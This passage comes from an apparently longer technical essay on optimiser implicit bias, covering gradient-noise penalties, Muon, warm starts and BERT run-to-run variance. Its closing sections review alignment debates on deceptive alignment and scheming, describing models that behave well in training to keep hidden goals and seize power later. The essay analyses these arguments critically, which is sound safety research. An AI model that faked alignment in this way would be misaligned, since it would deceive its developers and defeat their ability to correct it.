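where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single step of gradient descent ends at θ − η∇L. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out which modified loss would make gradient flow end at the same place as the step. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss cancels the extra term. Finite steps therefore act like a small penalty on steep slopes.

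Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this to one pass through m batches. Each step starts from a point that the earlier batches have already moved, so the second-order terms combine each batch with the ones before it. Averaging over all possible orders gives equal weight to every pair of different batches, but no batch ever combines with itself. Gradient flow on L does include these missing terms, and the difference again amounts to a penalty. The modified loss is

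L(θ) + (η/4) × [‖∇L_1‖² + … + ‖∇L_m‖²] / m

The average squared batch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance between batches. For small batches, this variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B, so its part of the penalty is proportional to η/B, where η is the step size. This agrees with the practice of raising the step size in proportion to the batch size, which keeps η/B constant.

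The derivation describes the average run and requires η × m to be small. In Geiping and colleagues' SGD runs, η reached 0.1 and m was 390, so η × m reached 39. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is extreme, but they found that adding the penalty explicitly can improve test accuracy when the steps are small, so the formula seems to capture a real effect.

The penalty also cannot rank exact fits. If the loss on every example is at its minimum, all the batch gradients are zero and so is the penalty. It can only influence which fit training approaches on the way. The diagonal linear network from the previous section, with the single example x = (1, 2) and target 5, shows how. When one weight in each pair u_i, v_i is close to zero, the squared gradient of the loss ½(error)² is

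4 × error² × (|β_1| + 4|β_2|)

This is 20 times the squared error near the fit (5, 0), 36 times near (1, 2) and 40 times near (0, 2.5). Finite steps therefore push slightly towards (5, 0), whereas gradient flow from small starting weights ends near (0, 2.5). The step size bias can oppose the gradient flow bias, and which one helps depends on the true rule.

Large steps also rule out some exact fits by making them unstable. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows if h is above 2/η. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20. In the earlier example of a × ReLU(bx), this rules out the weights (0.1, 10) but not (1, 1). But both pairs compute the same function, so a limit on curvature need not affect predictions. Maksym Andriushchenko and co-authors reported in 2022 that SGD with large steps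 learns sparse features, which would be a bias in what the network learns as well as in its curvature.

In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training runs at equal training loss instead of after equal time. In their controlled experiments, most effects of the learning rate disappeared, while those of batch size and Adam-style scaling remained. They mainly measured how training distributes its updates among the weights, so the results do not establish how much each setting affects test error.

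### When SGD would sample the posterior

Batch noise could also support the architecture explanation, if it made SGD sample from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the noise in the batch gradient had the same variance, s²/B, in every direction. SGD would then be a form of Langevin dynamics, with noise of variance η²s²/B per step in place of 2ηT. Its temperature would be

T = ηs² / (2B)

With small steps and a long enough run, SGD would visit each region of weight space with a density proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the training loss and T is a temperature set by the gradient noise. Because L is an average over N examples, T = 1/N would give the ordinary Bayesian posterior, provided that weight decay supplied the right prior. Stephan Mandt and co-authors developed this kind of analogy between SGD and Bayesian sampling in 2017. Real training does not meet the conditions on step size, run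 length or the prior.

The strength of the noise varies by direction. Hoffer and colleagues calculated that its covariance depends on the gradients of the individual examples. If no example's gradient has a component in some direction, neither does the noise. In the linear regression example with x = (1, 2), the noise therefore never moves the weights along the line of exact fits. Gradient descent samples the posterior in that model only because its starting weights are random. With squared loss, the noise also disappears once the network fits every example exactly, so SGD stops at that fit.

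Uneven noise makes SGD's distribution over weights differ from the posterior even when the network does not fit the data exactly. If the noise variance in direction i is s_i²/B and the curvature is h_i, the variance of the weights in that direction settles at ηs_i²/(2Bh_i), whereas the posterior variance is proportional to 1/h_i. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, SGD spreads equally in all directions, but the posterior variance is 100 times as large in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto as evidence that the noise is uneven enough to make SGD behave qualitatively differently from simple random motion near such points.

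The steps are also too large for the formula above to be accurate. For noise of constant variance, it holds only when ηh is close to zero, and at ηh = 1 the true variance is twice the value it gives. The analogy also treats successive batches as independent, but in practice each example appears once per pass. Smith and colleagues showed that the noise then cancels over a full pass, up to terms of order η².

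Finally, ordinary training is probably much too short to explore enough of the weight space to forget its starting point. Hoffer and colleagues found that the distance from the starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, if the weights cover some distance in 1,000 steps, covering twice that distance takes about a million. They interpreted this as a random walk over barriers in the loss, but this isn't proof, since the weights of Soudry and colleagues' linear classifier also grow logarithmically without any noise. Whatever its cause, such slow growth suggests that the approximate match that Mingard and colleagues measured needs another explanation, such as random starting weights combined with large differences in basin size.

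### Muon and the order of learning

Changing the update rule can alter the solution much more directly. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the modified-loss analysis to Adam and RMSProp. The clearest recent results, however, concern Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to approximately 1, so the weights move about as fast in directions where the gradient is weak as in directions where it is strong.

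Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that this removes a simplicity bias of gradient descent. In a product of two matrices with small starting weights, let σ be a singular value of the product and λ its target. In suitable units of time, the two methods follow

gradient flow: dσ/dt = σ(λ − σ)

simplified Muon: dσ/dt = √σ until σ reaches λ

Suppose two singular values both start at 0.001, and their targets are 10 and 1. When gradient flow has brought the stronger one to 5, the weaker one is still at 0.0025. With simplified Muon, both grow together until they reach 1, which is the weaker one's target but only a tenth of the stronger one's. Simplified Muon therefore skips the low-rank solutions that gradient flow favours.

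Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for tasks on which the difference affects generalisation. In one, a network had seven types of input and seven types of output, and the same simple rule connected all of them. They trained it on 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD worked on the other 35. In another task, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2 when trained with SGD, but did poorly on steps of −2 when trained with Muon.

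These results count against the claim that almost any method that fits the data will generalise. In these tasks, the optimiser determines whether the network finds the shared rule, a far larger effect than the few points from batch noise. However, the researchers designed the tasks to expose this difference and tested on combinations or steps that never occurred in training, which is harder than predicting new examples from the same source. They also did not measure what random drawing would have found.

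Gradient descent's bias does not always help. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with an added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it relied on the digit for longer, but when the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better because SGD concentrated on the pixel.

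### Small batches and Muon

Muon trains large models successfully despite lacking this bias in theory. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, suggested that batch noise restores it. When the parameter is a single number, Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same step. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 before taking the sign makes the average step about 0.08 for the smaller gradient and 0.16 for the larger, so the step is again nearly proportional to the gradient. Stronger features then grow faster than weaker ones, and the difference increases with depth.

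In plain SGD, by contrast, such noise does not change the average step. The effect of batch noise therefore depends on the update rule. Vyas and colleagues ran their single-pass experiments with SGD and variants of Adam, so their conclusion may not apply to Muon.

Jacobs and Burkholz tested the idea on a diagonal linear network with 20 layers and a target with five nonzero coefficients. Training with the sign of the full-batch gradient reached a low training loss, but the solution was dense and had a large error. With gradient noise, either from small batches or added at random to the full gradient, training recovered the sparse target.

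The effect in larger networks is less clear. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix that controls attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest, and validation accuracy tended to fall as batch size increased. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. That exceeds the variation between runs, but Jacobs and Burkholz did not show that such a small change affects how well the model predicts.

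### Equal errors from different functions

An optimiser can also change the function a network learns without changing its accuracy. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four types of network to forecast how much American share prices would fluctuate the next day. They trained each type with SGD, Adam and Muon, using the same starting weights and data order for all three.

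In 11 of 12 comparisons, networks trained with different optimisers disagreed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as networks from repeated runs of one optimiser. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of that error. The exception was the transformer, for which networks trained with Adam and Muon disagreed no more than those from repeated runs.

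The optimiser had a clear bias of its own on this task, but that bias hardly helped generalisation. This may be because the data are very noisy and contain little to learn, since simple linear models forecast about as well as the networks.

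## Whether the starting point and training path change the result

Guess and check draws each set of weights independently of the last, so its outcome depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the training set. Training is path dependent if a network's starting weights and the data it sees first affect what it finally learns. If ordinary training only sampled functions by volume, neither would have much effect.

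Differences between runs are not enough to show path dependence. Suppose two functions fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Two runs of guess and check will return different functions 42% of the time. Training is path dependent if a different kind of start, or a different order of data, changes these probabilities, for example to 0.1 and 0.9.

### Starting from memorised random labels

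In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately built a bad starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network with plain SGD until it fitted these labels, and then trained it on the original images with the true labels. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. All the networks ended with nearly 100% training accuracy.

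| Training on the true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The bad start lowered plain SGD's test accuracy by 29 percentage points, nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures and four image datasets, and the drop reached about 40 points on CIFAR-100.

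Plain SGD seems to make only the changes it needs to fit the new labels. The distance it moved, divided by the size of the final weights, was 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad start. With all three additions, it was 12.4. Most of that reflects shrinkage, because a relative distance of 12.4 requires starting weights at least 11 times as large as the final ones.

Neither explanation of generalisation easily accounts for this result. If training sampled fits by volume, or found simple functions from any starting point, earlier training on random labels would not affect the outcome. For a linear classifier, gradient descent does reach the widest margin from any starting point. But when Liu and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to separate two clusters of points, it found a nearly widest margin only when it started from random weights. When it started from weights trained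 on random labels, its boundary was contorted and passed close to the training points.

Those who credit the architecture can reply that nobody starts from such weights by accident. The optimiser probability P_OPT averages over the usual random starting weights, and a random network gives 50,000 images one particular set of random labels with an average probability of 10^−50,000. Scherlis and Belrose build this reply into a weaker version of the volume hypothesis, in which random initialisation distributes training runs fairly among the basins, so the optimiser does not have to move between them. This version is consistent with the experiment, but it makes the choice of starting weights essential to the explanation. It also requires evidence that the regions with large basins are the ones with a large volume of good fits.

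The other reply is that standard training practice removes the effect, as the last row of the table shows. However, momentum alone removed nearly all of it, and momentum does not penalise complicated functions. It adds most of the previous step to each new one, and at the setting that Liu and colleagues used, it makes steps in a steady direction up to ten times as long. Long steps may be enough to leave the bad region. If so, the optimiser fixes the problem, which gives the gradient-descent explanation some support.

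### Warm starts

Some unusual starting points are common in practice. A company that receives new data every day might continue training yesterday's network instead of starting again, which engineers call a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a dataset until they converged and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all the data from the beginning.

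| Data | Model and optimiser | Accuracy, fresh start | Accuracy, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The warm-started ResNets fitted the training data as well as networks trained from scratch, but their predictions on new data were usually less accurate. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to reduce accuracy. Logistic regression, a linear model whose loss has a single minimum, lost little accuracy. When images were added 1,000 at a time and training continued from the previous network each time, the accuracy gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch widened as the data accumulated.

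The reply that bad starts are rare does not apply here, because the warm start comes from training on real images with correct labels. The reply about regularisation is also weaker, because Ash and Adams tried weight decay and two other penalties, and none closed the gap. However, they did not use altered copies of the images, which helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their small fixed learning rate also gave low accuracy even from a fresh start. Some combinations of larger learning rates and smaller batches did close the gap, but training then took about as long as from scratch. The networks that generalised well had in effect started again, since their final weights had little correlation with the warm start.

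Ash and Adams found that a simpler remedy worked: multiplying all the weights by a number between 0 and 1 and adding a little random noise before each new round of training. Shrinking the weights of a ReLU network usually changes few or none of the labels it predicts, so training can produce a better network from a starting point that predicts nearly the same labels. This fits the earlier evidence that training stays close to its starting point when the starting weights are large.

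These losses are much smaller than the advantage over guessing. On CIFAR-10 with Adam, the warm start reduced that advantage by 3.6 points, from 68. This kind of path dependence therefore only slightly changes the explanation of why networks generalise at all. It matters more when the test inputs differ from the training data.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

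On new MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set on which shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will conclude that it does. The table covers pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

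| Type of pair | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copies were fairly consistent in the other five main HANS categories, though the last row shows that they could be consistently wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive minima, so small chance differences determine which one each copy reaches. This fits a later finding by Juneja and co-authors, which the 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports. They found that the copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss.

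But guess and check could produce the same spread. MNLI contains few examples on which the shortcut fails, so functions with and without it may both have substantial posterior probability, and independent draws would then differ as the BERT copies do. Showing path dependence would require comparing the share of copies that use the shortcut with the posterior probability of functions that use it, which McCoy and colleagues did not measure. The experiment does show that agreement on ordinary test data, the basis of most comparisons between SGD and the posterior, is weak evidence of agreement on other data.

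Small differences on an ordinary test set can also be misleading. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs each for two sizes of BERT on another sentence-pair task. The smaller model's error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of this came from the limited number of test examples. With unlimited test data, the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from differences in quality between its runs.

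Both BERT models are very small by current standards, and a larger model does not necessarily vary more on every task. For example, the GPT-2 model that Vyas and colleagues switched from small to large batches seems to have been insensitive to its training path.

### Why alignment researchers ask about path dependence

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two systems may behave identically in training and differently afterwards, and then only the inductive bias of training can decide which one results. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applies this to models that behave well in training only because it helps them achieve another goal later. He compares three kinds of model, all of which understand perfectly what their developers want:

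- An internally aligned model has the training objective as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well so that it survives training with that goal intact.

Hubinger argues that if path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, models learn rough substitutes for the objective. In one experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game, and it learned to go right instead. Hubinger expects a capable model to understand that it is in training before its substitutes become perfect, which would make internal alignment unlikely. Corrigible alignment requires an exact internal reference to what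 the developers want, and training would have to correct many small errors in it. Deceptive alignment only requires the existing substitutes to become long-term goals. The model then has a reason to use everything it knows about the training objective, so its performance improves at once.

If path dependence is low, every run ends at much the same simple solution, so the result depends on which kind of model is simplest. Hubinger compares internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models. He assumes that all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in the length of their goals. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole training objective and a corrigibly aligned one an exact reference to it, while a deceptively aligned model can have the shortest long-term goal available. Deception requires extra computation,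 because the model has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its goal, but Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception. He points to a translation task on which the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss, and infers that a bias towards little computation generalises badly.

He concludes that deception is more likely in both cases, but he does not know by how much. The non-deceptive model might be 10 bits more complex, or 10,000. If probability were proportional to 2^−K, a 10-bit difference would make deception about a thousand times as likely, and a 10,000-bit difference would make it 10^3010 times as likely.

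Hubinger cites the BERT experiment as evidence for high path dependence, although it does not separate path dependence from a spread-out posterior. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, for which he cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues. This step in his argument rests on small image classifiers tested on images from the same source as their training data. If a model were deceptive, the deception would show only on inputs unlike those in training. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD and the posterior behaved quite differently on one such kind of input, corrupted images.

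The simplicity argument has another gap even if training does sample from the posterior. Hubinger measures simplicity by description length, but a network's prior does not follow description length closely, as parity shows.

### Counting the goals that fit

Other arguments about deception rely on counting possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives their general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

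The best-known examples come from Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. He uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. He roughly estimates a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its situation, if developers trained it with current methods on long, realistic tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote two of his arguments. The strict one is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one. The hazy one, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless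 something explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits the 992 problems fails on the rest. The network still generalised. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction because it treats them all as equally likely, while training strongly favours some over others.

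They also object that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting "schemer" and "non-schemer" as two options gives a 50% chance of a schemer, while counting every possible goal separately gives nearly 100%. They doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could fill in at random. They see a goal as a way of summarising patterns of behaviour, which training shapes directly.

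In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth defend a corrected count that weights each possibility by the inductive bias of training. More parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. Hubinger and Wentworth think it still favours schemers. Another commenter asks what counting contributes once the possibilities are weighted. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, nearly all possible values for its probability of heads are wrong, but one can still be confident that the probability is close to 0.6.

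The addition example refutes the strict argument, but its comparison of scheming to overfitting is limited because more data eliminates functions that overfit without eliminating schemers. A schemer behaves correctly on every training example by assumption, so adding data of the same kind leaves the ratio of schemers to non-schemers in the posterior the same as in the prior. Neither the success of networks on ordinary test data nor a count of goals reveals this ratio, so the test results give little support to either Carlsmith's 25% or Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% or less.

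A commenter who shares their doubts cites the coin game, where moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek it, even though many stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence that training tends to produce natural rules rather than strange ones. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, and a model that could scheme would also collect the coin in those levels.

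Belrose and Pope add that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions that respond little to small changes in input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it has left training. The evidence for this bias comes mainly from strings of bits, small images and untrained networks, and language models can learn sharp distinctions when training rewards them. The BERT copies provide some evidence from language, since their training data rarely required them to identify which noun was the subject, and on average they got only 19% of the swapped sentences right.
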